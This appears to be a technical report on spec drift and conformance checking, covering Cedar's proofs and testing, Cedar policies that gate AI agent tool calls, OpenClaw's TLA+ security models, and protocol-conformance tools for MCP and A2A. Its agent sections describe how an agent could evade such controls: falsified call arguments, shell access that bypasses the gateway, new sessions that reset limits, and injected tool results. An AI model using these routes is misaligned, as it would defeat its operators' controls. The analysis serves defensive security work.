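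The choice of language probably explains much of this. The experts first wrote models in specialised modelling languages and planned to build tools to compare these with the Rust code. They switched to writing the models in Rust after discussing long-term maintenance with the team. Later they realised that unit tests could use the models as stand-ins for real components, so an engineer who adds a feature often has to update the model to make the new unit tests work, and an outdated model breaks the build.

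The disadvantage is that a Rust model doesn't come with a model checker or a proof. Bornholt and colleagues had only begun to experiment with proving properties of theirs. A hash table is simple enough to trust without either, but approval rules are subtler, and a program that implements the wrong rule would be a poor reference.

### Cedar: a proved model and a separate engine

Cedar, a language for authorization policies, combines a reference model with proofs. Each policy permits or forbids a principal, such as a user, to perform an action on a resource, and may include conditions. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

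*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this engine. The model has 1,673 lines of Lean, plus 5,714 lines of proofs, and the production version has 15,693 lines of Rust. The proofs show, for example, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy and that the order of policies makes no difference. The longest proof is about the validator, which checks policies against a schema that describes the types of an application's users, resources and actions. It shows that if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy on a request that fits the schema can't cause a type error.

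These proofs apply only to the Lean model. To check that the Rust engine matches the model, the team uses differential random testing. A generator produces a policy, some data and a request. The model and the engine both evaluate these inputs, and the test fails if their answers differ. Each set of tests runs for six hours a day, and most sets cover millions of inputs.

A random policy will usually mention users or attributes that don't exist, so the generator first creates a schema, then data that fits it, then policies and requests that refer to that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in one typical run were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

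The method suits Cedar because, as with MongoDB's merge rules, the result depends only on the input.

AWS could have deployed Cedar's verified code itself, and it did something similar for the engine that checks its customers' permissions across the cloud. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how engineers rebuilt that engine in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and compiled it to readable Java. Before deploying it, they compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples from production. Cedar's developers considered compiling their Lean model to C, but few programmers know Lean, it lacked useful libraries, and the generated C code would have been hard to debug.

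### Changing the specification language

Cedar's original model was written in Dafny, which can prove many simple properties automatically, but the validator proof needed so much manual detail that this automation was little help. In October 2023, Cedar's *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* proposed moving the model to Lean before it grew any larger.

The plan was to port each component's model from Dafny to Lean, start testing it against the Rust engine, and only then port its proofs. The Dafny version would stay in use until the Lean proofs were complete, so Cedar would always have a verified model. Both models would have to agree with the same Rust engine. The team deprecated the Dafny version in March 2024. The validator proof grew from about 2,000 lines to 4,686, and AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the proof took 18 person-days.

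### What proofs and comparisons found

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4, all in the validator |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11, mostly in the parser and formatter |

Disselkoen and colleagues report 21 bugs found by the last two methods, ten of them by comparison with the model. Some of those ten were in the model itself, which, for example, rejected the valid IP address "::". In another case, the Rust engine accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model did not. In a third, neither was clearly wrong. An early version of Cedar could return the length of a string, but the engine and the model measured length in different units. The team removed the feature because it would have confused users.

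Proofs and tests found different kinds of bugs. The validator never finished on certain inputs, and the team discovered this only because Lean requires a proof of termination. The tests were very unlikely to generate such an input. Disselkoen and colleagues list eight other bugs that the tests missed, some because no test called the relevant function or produced malformed policies. The most worrying was in the Rust engine's implementation of `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. Millions of matching answers are good evidence of correctness, but the generated inputs did not reveal this bug, which could have given the wrong people access.

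AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. This rule guards against spec drift and is easy to enforce because one team maintains everything, but following it takes continuous work. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hand-written test-input generator took about six months to draft and has about 5,400 lines. Developers changed it in 39 of the 41 months after its release.

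Ng and colleagues have now derived a generator automatically. They used the language model Claude Opus 5.0 to turn the validator into 159 logical relations and to prove that the relations match it. A tool then produced about 54,500 lines of generator and supporting code from the relations. When Cedar changes, developers could update the relations and derive the generator again. They would still have to repair any proofs that no longer hold, which Lean would identify.

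### Cedar as a gate for tool calls

AWS introduced Cedar policies for AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents, in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). The feature became generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

An AgentCore gateway is a service between an agent and the remote tools it uses. Once a team attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every tool call that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how a call becomes a Cedar request. The principal is the user the agent acts for, and facts about the user come from a signed token. The tool is the action, and the gateway is the resource. The call's arguments go into a record named `context.input`.

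One example policy lets an agent apply a bulk discount if the token identifies a Platinum customer and the order has at least 50 items, none of them limited editions or seasonal specials. The gateway enforces this policy regardless of why the model proposed the discount, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can't create an exception. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the policies would always refuse.

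Cedar can also analyse the policies themselves by translating them into logical formulas for an automatic solver. This analysis can detect a policy that allows everything or nothing, and can compare two versions of a policy set. In one of AWS's examples, a developer changes the exception for limited editions so that it applies only to orders above 200. An order for 73 limited editions used to fail and now passes, so the analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. Lean's *A Unified Platform for Verification, Programming, and AI* lists this kind of analysis as proved correct, apart from the solver and the code that prepares its input, which users have to trust.

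### What Cedar's proofs do not cover

According to Cedar's security guide, Cedar's developers are responsible for implementing the language correctly. An agent's safety also depends on the policies and on everything that happens before the engine receives a request.

A policy can be wrong even if the engine evaluates it correctly. AgentCore lets people describe a rule in English, and a language model drafts the Cedar policy. The analysis would reject a refund limit that allows every amount, but it can't detect that someone who wrote $5,000 meant $500.

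A program has to translate each tool call into a Cedar request, and its interpretation of the call must match the tool's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in an add-on that connects Cedar to the web framework Express. The add-on sometimes chose the Cedar action from the whole web address, including the query string after the question mark, while Express used only the path to choose which code to run. An attacker could alter the query string so that Cedar evaluated a different action from the one Express performed. The theorems about Cedar still held, because the engine correctly evaluated the request it received.

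A missing field could also disable a rule, because Cedar ignores any policy whose condition causes an error. Suppose one policy permits all refunds and another forbids those above $1,000. If the translation dropped the amount, the forbid policy would cause an error and a refund above $1,000 would go through. The validator rules out such errors only for requests that fit the schema. AgentCore generates the schema from the tools' descriptions, so an outdated description is a possible source of drift. AWS's documentation is also not entirely consistent about which context is available. Its page on schema constraints lists only `context.input`, while its article on why AgentCore uses Cedar also uses `context.system.now` for the current time.

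The customer's tier comes from the token, so the model can't change it, but the model does write the call's arguments. One of AWS's example Cedar policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from those arguments in `context.input`. If the model gives a recent date for an old order, Cedar will correctly apply the rule to a false date. The policy alone therefore doesn't enforce the 90-day limit, though the tool could look up the real date or a trusted service could supply it. The discount policy has the same problem, because the model also fills in the list of product types.

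Teams can add their own code, called an interceptor, to change a request before Cedar evaluates it. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* recommends this for adding information that policies need. It is a reasonable way to supply the real order date, but a bug in the interceptor can then cause a wrong decision. Data can also change as it passes between programs. GitLab's *CedarJava has type confusion vulnerability* describes a flaw that could confuse the types of values passed from Java code to Cedar's Rust engine.

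The policies apply only to calls that go through the gateway. If an agent can also run shell commands and has a password for the refund system, it can send the refund directly, and Cedar never receives a request. Anthropic's permission policies have a similar gap for custom tools. Closing this gap requires network rules and careful handling of passwords, which Cedar's proofs don't cover.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

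Cedar considers each request on its own, so it can't express a rule such as "sell shares only after somebody has approved the sale". At the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can express such rules. AgentCore supports Dogwood too. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood computes an answer from the recorded history and adds it to the request's context. Cedar then decides as usual. In effect, Dogwood is a runtime monitor that can block a call before it happens, whereas PObserve reports a violation afterwards. Teams can also set a policy to log its decisions without enforcing them.

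The main example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale if an approval for the same stock and number of shares occurred within the past hour. The approval stays in the history after the first sale, so it also permits an identical second sale within that hour. In the approval specification, `Run(c)` uses up the approval, but this policy has no such step. A team could add a rule that forbids two identical sales within an hour, but this would also block a second sale that had its own approval.

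Overlapping calls cause another problem. Suppose a policy limits total transfers to $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the policy counts only completed transfers, all three are allowed because none has completed yet, whereas if it counts requests, the third is refused. InfoQ reports that the two policies differ by a single word. A test that sends one transfer at a time would not reveal the difference.

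If a team adds or updates a temporal policy while agents are working, AgentCore ends the sessions that are using temporal policies, and each agent has to start a new session with an empty history. This prevents the engine from applying new rules to old events, but it also resets every running total. An agent that had already transferred $4,000 under the $5,000 limit could then transfer another $5,000.

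A count can also restart without a policy change. AWS warns that each new session starts a new count, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. If the agent's own code can choose the identifier, it can escape a limit by starting a new session. Temporal policies also don't cover calls between a gateway and targets in another AWS account or region.

Cedar's analysis tools don't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions, so they can't check whether an updated approval rule is more permissive than the old one. Dogwood also doesn't yet support rules about what must eventually happen, though they are planned. Without a deadline, the required event could always still happen later, so a log can't show that such a rule was broken, and a gate that decides on one call at a time can't enforce it.

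## OpenClaw: TLA+ models of an agent runtime and their link to its code

OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that people run on their own machines and use through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its agents can use the shell, files and a web browser, according to OSSASAI's *OCSAS*, a third-party security standard for OpenClaw. In January 2026 the project, then called Clawdbot and briefly Moltbot, published TLA+ models of its security rules.

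A long-running program called the Gateway coordinates everything in OpenClaw. According to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), when a message arrives, OpenClaw converts it to a common format, chooses an agent and a session, calls the language model, runs the tools the model requests, and stores the results and logs.

OpenClaw's *Formal Verification (Security Models)* (2026) appeared on 26 January with a first set of claims, and the project added models of overlapping requests and retries a day later. The first version included a warning that the models are not the full TypeScript program and could drift from it. The results hold only within the bounds TLC explored, and some assume correct deployment and configuration.

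### What the models claim

A Gateway that listens only on the loopback address accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. According to the claim about gateway exposure, listening beyond loopback without a login can let an outsider take control, and a token or password stops anyone who doesn't have it.

OpenClaw can also run commands on other connected machines, called nodes, and it labels this its highest-risk capability. In the models, a command runs on a node only if the node has declared it and an allowlist includes it. If the operator has turned on approvals, a person must also approve the command. Each approval is a token that works only once, the same rule as `runs[c] <= grants[c]` in the approval specification.

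A stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code, and the owner decides whether to approve it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, codes expire after an hour and at most three requests can be pending at once. The models are meant to show that the expiry time and the cap are respected, even when requests overlap, and that repeated requests from the same sender don't create duplicates.

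The claim about sessions is that direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless somebody has explicitly linked them or configured OpenClaw otherwise. If two people shared a session, the agent could reveal to one of them something private the other had written.

The remaining claims concern incoming messages. For example, if a messaging service delivers the same event twice, OpenClaw should process it once.

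### Green models and red models

*clawdbot-formal-models*, which was hosted on vignesh07's GitHub account, describes its models as a security regression suite. A "green" model should pass its check. A "red" model is a variant with a deliberate bug, and TLC should find a violation in it. OpenClaw's documentation lists 18 green models and 17 red ones.

For example, if `Run(c)` in the approval specification has `approved' = approved` instead of `approved' = approved \ {c}`, running a call no longer uses up its approval. TLC will then find the behaviour request, approve, run, run, in which `runs[c]` is 2 and `grants[c]` is 1.

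This result shows that a specification can violate the property and that TLC detects the violation, so the green model's pass is not due to a property that is always true or a model in which nothing happens. In etcd's review, a red model would have exposed the one-state configuration immediately by passing when it should have failed.

But both results are about the specifications. TLC doesn't read OpenClaw's TypeScript, so it would still report one pass and one violation even if the TypeScript contained the same bug as the red model. To find out whether a check would detect that bug in the program, someone has to deliberately introduce it there.

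The pair of models for overlapping pairing requests is more informative than most because it shows a reviewer what to look for in the code. Suppose two requests are pending, the cap is three, and two more arrive together. If OpenClaw counts the pending requests in one step and stores the new one in another, it can count two pending requests both times and accept both new ones, leaving four pending. The red model separates the two steps, while the green model performs them as one, as a lock would ensure. The green model assumes that the code has this lock, and only the code can confirm it.

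### The script that read the source code

The models' README describes one kind of conformance check. A script extracts the tool groups and aliases defined in OpenClaw's `tool-policy.ts` and saves them to a file in the models' repository. A group is a named set of tools that a policy can refer to as a unit, and an alias is another name for a tool. vignesh07 planned an automatic job, "Mode B", that would regenerate this file from the current source and fail if the result differed from the saved copy.

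If an operator forbids a group that contains the shell tool, and a developer later moves that tool to another group, the operator's policy no longer forbids the shell even though its text hasn't changed. The script would catch this because the group's contents have changed. It would also catch a renamed tool in a group, or an alias that now points to a different tool. These checks are useful because many permission rules refer to tools by name.

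The script would miss any change that doesn't affect the groups and aliases. The extracted file would stay the same if a developer made OpenClaw start a command before using up its approval, even though a crash could then let the command run twice. It would also stay the same if a new feature ran commands without calling the approval code, or if a tool gained new powers but kept its name and group. Catching these changes would require a trace or a test that tries a forbidden step.

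OpenClaw built a weaker version of the planned job. This version, *Formal models (informational conformance)*, ran on every pull request. It regenerated the constants, compared them with the saved copy, and ran 51 green models and a similar number of red ones. If the constants differed, it posted a comment on the pull request that described the check as "informational", and the developer could still merge the change.

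Most of the model checking in this job revealed little about the pull request. The job passed only the constants extracted from OpenClaw's code to the models' repository, so any model that didn't use them would give the same result for every pull request. The job continued regardless of the red models' results, so it would not have flagged one that stopped failing. It also left out both models of the race between pairing requests, although OpenClaw's documentation listed them.

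The comparison of constants also had a practical weakness, because the saved copy was in a different repository, under one person's account. If someone merged a change to the tool groups without the copy being updated, every later pull request would get the same warning, even one that only corrected a spelling mistake. Developers soon learn to ignore a warning like that. Cedar's team avoids this problem with its rule against releasing the engine with an outdated model.

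The OpenClaw maintainers had deleted the job by mid-March 2026, after it had existed for at most seven weeks. The change that removed it, *CI: remove formal models conformance workflow*, includes no explanation.

### What became of the models

In May 2026, OpenClaw told readers to download the models' repository and run TLC themselves. By July, it reported that the repository could not be found on GitHub and advised readers to ask the maintainers before assuming that the models were gone. It also said that there was no automatic integration with the main repository "yet". This was accurate in July, but "yet" wrongly suggests that there had never been one, when the maintainers had built such an integration and removed it.

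The late October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* still lists each claim with the names of its green and red models. But it now says that the models "were maintained" in the separate repository and that instructions for reproducing the results are unavailable while that repository is not public. There is still no automatic integration.

The repository may only have moved. Its documented address changed along with the project's name, and OpenClaw's *Fix repository links in formal-verification.md (#10200)* once changed the link from the newest name back to the oldest. Someone may also still be running the models privately. But an outsider can't tell whether the October text describes models that anyone has checked recently.

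The claim about commands referred to the function `nodes.run` in January and to `exec host=node` by May, but the names of the models stayed the same. Somebody may have updated the model along with the text, or only the text. A reader with access to the model could find out which in minutes.

OSSASAI's *formal verification*, part of an outside scheme, accepts a platform's formal models as evidence that the platform's core security rules hold. OSSASAI's standard for OpenClaw refers specifically to OpenClaw's models. The scheme also recommends running formal checks automatically whenever security-sensitive code changes, which OpenClaw did only briefly and in part.

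### Published vulnerabilities in the same areas

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. The Gateway's connection interface accounted for 121, the handling of incoming messages for 119, and the rules for executing commands for 77. The models dealt with all three areas, so their subjects were sensible choices. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) also found that OpenClaw's security problems cluster around a few recurring failures at boundaries.

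An advisory in a modelled area doesn't by itself show drift, because the model and the code may never have matched.

**Gateway exposure.** *ASTELD* (2026) traces one group of vulnerabilities to OpenClaw's assumption that every connection from the same machine is legitimate. A malicious web page open in the user's browser also connects from the same machine. The documented claim did not cover this fault because it is about Gateways that listen beyond that machine. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how the Gateway mishandles connection settings and leaks credentials. The claim that a token stops outsiders still holds in that case, because an attacker with the token no longer counts as an outsider.

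**Approvals.** The model's rule is that nobody can use an approval twice. Many of the published faults concern a different question, namely what exactly the person approved:

- An approval for one node could be reused on another, because it did not record which node it was for. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.23, according to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj*.
- An approved command could be reused with different environment settings (OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* gives 2026.2.26 as the planned fix).
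- A script could change between its approval and its execution. GitLab records that a first fix on 7 March missed two kinds of script and that a second fix two days later covered them.
- The program that ran could differ from the one the approver saw, as GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) reports. In a related fault, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), the approver saw only the beginning of a very long command.

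Reuse across nodes comes closest to the modelled claim. Suppose a user approves a command once and it runs on two nodes. If the model treats both runs as the same call c, then `runs[c]` is 2 and `grants[c]` is 1, which breaks the rule. If the model has only one node, it can't represent the fault. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't specify how many nodes the model has. The advisory lists every version up to 2026.2.22-2 as affected, so the fault may be older than the model and isn't evidence that the model and code drifted apart.

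A token model would normally leave out the other faults in the list because it only counts approvals and runs. One approval followed by one run looks correct even if the script changed in between or the approver saw the wrong text. The state mapping also matters, because the rule protects people only if c includes everything that affects the command and the approver sees all of it.

The models cover the rule that a command run on a node needs approval when approvals are turned on, and one critical fault in the program broke that rule. Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* describes how a client that had logged in to the Gateway could bypass the approval check. The green model could still pass because the bypass was in the code. Finding it would have required a test that tried to run an unapproved command this way on the real Gateway.

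**Pairing limits.** Corgea's *OpenClaw has cross-account DM pairing authorization bypass via unscoped pairing store access* describes a fault affecting channels where the owner has several accounts. If the owner approved a sender for one account, another account could accept that sender too. The documented claims cover expiry, the cap and duplicates, but not which account an approval applies to. Version 2026.2.26 fixed the fault by storing approvals separately for each account.

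The same version was also the first affected by a second fault. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41346* (2026) explains that OpenClaw still applied the cap on pending requests to the whole channel, so requests to one account could reach the cap and block new users of another. The change to separate accounts probably did not update the cap. The fault gave nobody access, but it could stop legitimate users from pairing.

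Here the program satisfied the model's property that requests can't exceed the maximum "for a channel", since they stayed within the maximum of three per channel. But the property was wrong for a channel with several accounts, so checking the code against it more carefully would only have confirmed that the code matched it.

The fix in version 2026.3.31 changed this, and OpenClaw now documents a cap of three pending requests for each account on a channel. A channel with two accounts can therefore have six, which breaks the claim if "channel" means the whole channel. OpenClaw's October page still uses the old wording. This is the clearest sign of drift in the record, but the drift is between two pages of documentation. The model's "channel" may mean one account on a channel, in which case the model is still right and only the description is imprecise.

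**Session isolation.** On 16 January 2026, OpenClaw's *Session Management* (2026) gave the default as a single main session for all direct messages. Eleven days later, the project claimed that its models kept direct messages "isolated by default". This was not drift either, because the documentation contradicted itself from the beginning.

The default changed over time. At one stage, OpenClaw documented that command-line setup chose separate sessions automatically, which made the claim true for users who set it up that way. By September, OpenClaw's *access control* again described the shared session as the default and recommended separate sessions for inboxes that several people use. The October page corrects the claim about defaults but keeps the older claim that different people's messages don't share a session unless somebody has configured it, which is hard to reconcile with a shared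 default.

Two security advisories from February concern other routes into a session. GitLab's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program with a valid token choose which session its messages entered. The model's claim is about direct messages from people, so it doesn't apply to this flaw. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) describes how the tools that let an agent list, read and write to sessions could reach more of them than some operators intended. Even if OpenClaw had put every person's messages in the right session, as the model requires, an agent could still have used one of these tools to read them from another session.

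## AgentConform: testing agent protocols against models built from their documents

OpenClaw's models described one program, but an agent runtime also exchanges messages with programs that other people wrote, often through a shared protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), originally from Google, lets one agent hand a task to another. Machine-readable schemas define the message format, but most of the rules about who may send what, and when, are written in English.

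Most programmers use a protocol through a software development kit (SDK), a library for building clients and servers. MCP has ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language. If an SDK omits a rule, so does every runtime built on it, unless the runtime's programmers add the rule. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Python and TypeScript SDKs alone have over 97 million downloads a month.

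*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presented AgentConform, a tool that builds TLA+ models from protocol documents and tests SDKs against them. This is harder than keeping one specification matched to one program, because the model also has to match the documents. The March paper gave mostly totals and withheld details until the affected projects had time to respond. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, appears to be the full version. It covers the same five protocols with the same method but calls the tool AgentThread.

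### From prose to a test

AgentConform's method has six steps:

1. People collect the protocol's documents, schemas, examples and code. They rank these sources, so that the normative text overrides a schema and a schema overrides code.
2. They extract every clause that affects behaviour, safety or authority, and record its source and strength. The strengths are MUST, SHOULD, MAY and "not specified", which marks a topic the documents don't cover. SHOULD means that a programmer may ignore the clause for a good reason.
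3. They convert the clauses into records with fixed fields, such as who acts, under what conditions, and what changes. Each action is a protocol action that the documents allow, an environment action such as a token expiring, or an adversary action by an attacker. A reader can then see whether a failure requires an attacker.
4. A compiler turns the records into a TLA+ model. Conditions become guards on actions, and changes become formulas with primed variables.
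5. TLC checks each of eleven security principles in a separate run, so every principle that fails has its own counterexample.
6. A hand-written adapter translates the counterexample into calls to a real SDK, and the tool tests the principle again after each call.

The last step is a form of test generation, but it starts from the model's failures, whereas MongoDB generated its tests from permitted behaviours.

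Zheng and Zhang extracted 37 clauses from eight MCP documents. Other counts are much higher. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, found 275 clauses in a mid-2025 edition of MCP, of which only 59 were unconditional MUSTs. Sun and colleagues extracted 485 rules from the November 2025 edition. Some of the difference must come from how people divide sentences into clauses, but a model built from 37 clauses probably leaves out many of the protocol's rules.

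### A credential that outlives its session

One counterexample concerns the token that a client uses to prove its identity to an MCP server. The relevant clause is a recommendation: "Servers SHOULD enforce token expiration and rotation". The principle that Zheng and Zhang check is stricter, and requires the server to revoke a session's credential when the session closes:

`session_state[s] = "CLOSED" => credentials[s] = "REVOKED"`

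In simplified form, TLC finds this behaviour:

| Step | Session | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none |
| The client opens a session | active | valid |
| The client closes the session | closed | valid |

The last state violates the principle even though no attacker is involved. The adapter replays the behaviour by opening and closing a session through the MCP SDK. Zheng and colleagues report that the SDK also fails the check.

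The result is less alarming than it sounds. A server whose tokens expire after ten minutes follows the clause and still violates the principle. A user with several sessions open on one token might not want closing one to end the others. TLC also contributed little to the discovery. The documents don't require revocation when a session closes, so the model has no such step, and the principle was bound to fail. TLC mainly provided a precise sequence of steps to replay.

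### Deciding what is wrong

A counterexample can come from a fault in the protocol, the program or the model. Zheng and Zhang use five labels to separate these cases. The last column below gives the repair each would usually need.

| Label | Meaning | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-Fail | The documents allow the unsafe behaviour | Strengthen the documents |
| Impl-Fail | The documents forbid it, but the program does it | Fix the program |
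| Both-Fail | The documents allow it and the program does it | Change both |
| Model-Fail | The model assumes something the documents don't support | Fix the model |
| Ambiguity-Fail | The documents have more than one reasonable reading | Clarify the documents |

MongoDB's and CCF's engineers had to make similar decisions for each mismatch, but they could ask the people who wrote the code what they had intended. The text of a public protocol may be ambiguous. For example, *Strabo* (2026) points out that A2A leaves it unclear whether an agent may resume a cancelled task. One SDK could allow this and another refuse it, and both would arguably follow A2A. For an ambiguous clause, the June version of the tool adds an action to the model for each reading, so that TLC explores them all.

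A separate label shows whether each principle restates a MUST, restates a SHOULD, or is the researchers' own addition. Only failures of principles that restate a MUST count as non-conformance. The credential failure is a "Both-Fail" based on a SHOULD, so neither the SDK nor the server broke a requirement.

The clearest non-conformance in the June paper concerns a rule that servers must sanitise their tools' output by removing harmful content. Five malicious texts passed through the SDK unchanged, but the rule applies to servers, and a programmer could add filtering to a server built with the SDK. Tests of three official example servers are better evidence. None of them filtered any of the 11 attacks that the researchers tried. It is still unclear how a server that fetches web pages could remove every sentence that a model might treat as an instruction.

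### The results for five protocols

The March paper reports 33 violations in a table of five protocols by eleven principles, supported by 42 tests of real software. It doesn't say which 33 of the 55 combinations failed. The June paper prints the whole table, now with 35 failures, and describes 80 tests. Its totals for each protocol are:

| Protocol | Failed | Of these, confirmed in software | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
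|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All five protocols fail the principles on credentials, user consent, audit records and refusing by default when something goes wrong. These failures may reflect the choice of principles as much as flaws in the protocols, which leave many controls to the application. For example, a runtime can ask for approval before every tool call even if MCP only recommends it.

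Some principles are also stricter in TLA+ than in words. The rule on delegation is meant to stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has:

`delegation[a][b] \subseteq original_caps[a]`

Suppose agent A lets agent B use a tool and wants B to share it with agent C. When B shares it, the formula fails because the tool wasn't among B's original capabilities. The audit principle requires every state to have at least as many audit records as messages. A program that sends each message and then logs it violates this principle between the two steps, even though it logs every message.

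The results also depend on how people read the documents. In March, Zheng and Zhang called ANP the "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and described it as the least mature of the five protocols, with a minimal message format and vague rules for closing sessions. In the June paper, ANP is the "Agent Network Protocol", passes the checks on both message format and session closing, and has the strongest built-in security of the five. The two papers may have relied on different documents.

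The June figures aren't fully consistent with each other either. TLC found 24 violations in the five separate models, so at least 11 of the 35 failures must come from something else, such as the combined models or a reading of the clauses. The summary of software tests lists two confirmed failures for ANP and six for the Agent Client Protocol, but the main table lists none for either. The models are also small, with at most 12 operations per behaviour.

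### When a runtime combines protocols

Zheng and Zhang consider their results on combined protocols the most important. They joined pairs of protocol models through a "bridge", which represents the runtime or other software that carries data between the two protocols. In five combined models, 20 of the 21 properties failed. In one of these models, a malicious tool result arrives through MCP, and the bridge then gives an A2A agent more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's model contains this behaviour on its own.

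In the June paper's eight combined models, 30 of 43 properties failed. The lower rate is probably not an improvement, because 12 of the 43 are controls, such as a check that the bridge doesn't invent a login. If all the controls passed, 30 of the remaining 31 properties failed.

These results are good evidence that the protocols don't require a bridge to protect anything. They are much weaker evidence about deployed runtimes, which may have their own protection, such as an approval step or a Cedar policy. Only nine of the 80 software tests involved combinations, and four of those relied on source code or types instead of running the combination. The runtime's developers have to supply the missing rule, and would have to specify and check it there.

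### The revision that removed sessions

Zheng and Zhang cite the November 2024 edition of MCP, but they also quote MCP's authorization rules. By their own account, MCP added OAuth, a standard for granting access, only in March 2025, so they evidently used more than one edition. The June paper uses the edition of 25 November 2025, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) compares with its successor of 28 July 2026.

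The new edition has no protocol-level sessions and no opening handshake. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Operators can therefore spread requests across several machines without a shared session store (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A release candidate had been public since 21 May, according to PPC Land (2026), so the session model was about to become outdated when the June paper appeared.

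Suppose someone updates the model by deleting the actions that open and close sessions, but keeps the credential principle. The principle now passes because no session is ever closed, so the condition before the arrow is always false, even though tokens last as long as before. Lamport recommends testing for this kind of empty success. A useful replacement would refer to something that still exists, such as a requirement that servers reject expired tokens, or handles that belong to another user. The old software test would break more visibly, since its first call is the handshake.

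The older findings still matter for programs that use older editions. According to Model Context Protocol, SDKs adopt new editions on their own schedules. But Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that session identifiers were optional even under the November 2025 edition. The session model therefore did not fit every server then either.

### MCP's official tests

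The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has its own conformance suite, which runs test scenarios against clients and servers. Under a newer rule, a change to observable behaviour can't become final until someone adds a test scenario for it. A file must also list every MUST and SHOULD in the change, with a test for each or a reason for leaving it out. The project adopted the rule because SDK developers translate English into code, and "every translation is an opportunity for drift". Carleton (2026), an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, describes the July 2026 edition of the protocol as the first to require such tests.

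The file resembles AgentConform's list of clauses, but the protocol's maintainers keep it, so it is more likely to stay current. But older clauses don't need an entry, a failed SHOULD test produces only a warning, and the person who checks that the file is complete doesn't have to review the tests.

Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, the results affect an SDK's official rating. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate and Tier 2 requires 80%, not counting experimental features or tests whose correctness is in dispute. An SDK can lose its tier if tests fail continuously for four weeks. In August 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed five SDKs in Tier 1 (TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust), two in Tier 2 and three in Tier 3.

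In an August audit, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* attributes almost all the failures to OAuth. The developers list every expected failure in advance, which makes a new one easy to notice, but OpenClaw's check had no such list.

### What a perfect score can miss

Sun and colleagues ran the official suite on a Python and a TypeScript SDK, and both passed all 42 applicable checks. Their tool, MCPGuard, then found 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript one, and the SDKs' developers confirmed the gaps in both. These tests used the November 2025 edition, so they don't show how well the newer rule works.

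MCPGuard compares each constraint in MCP's schema with the SDK's validation code, then tries a value that the SDK should reject. One field must contain a number between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001. The official suite mostly sent valid messages, so it was unlikely to find such gaps, as were the tests generated from the approval specification.

For rules in prose, a language model reads the relevant functions and flags missing checks. Closer examination confirmed only 5 of its 39 suspicions, compared with 27 of 44 from the schema comparison. In one false alarm, the function had no check, but an outer layer of the SDK rejected the request. A team that used a language model to look for drift without testing its suspicions would spend most of its time on false alarms.

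Most of the 32 confirmed gaps look minor, since 21 concern the format of values such as web addresses. But they do affect deployed software. All 32 public servers that Sun and colleagues tested accepted malformed web addresses during the handshake. Of the 21 servers that supported resource requests, 15 rejected a request with a malformed identifier, so some servers perform checks that the SDK omits.

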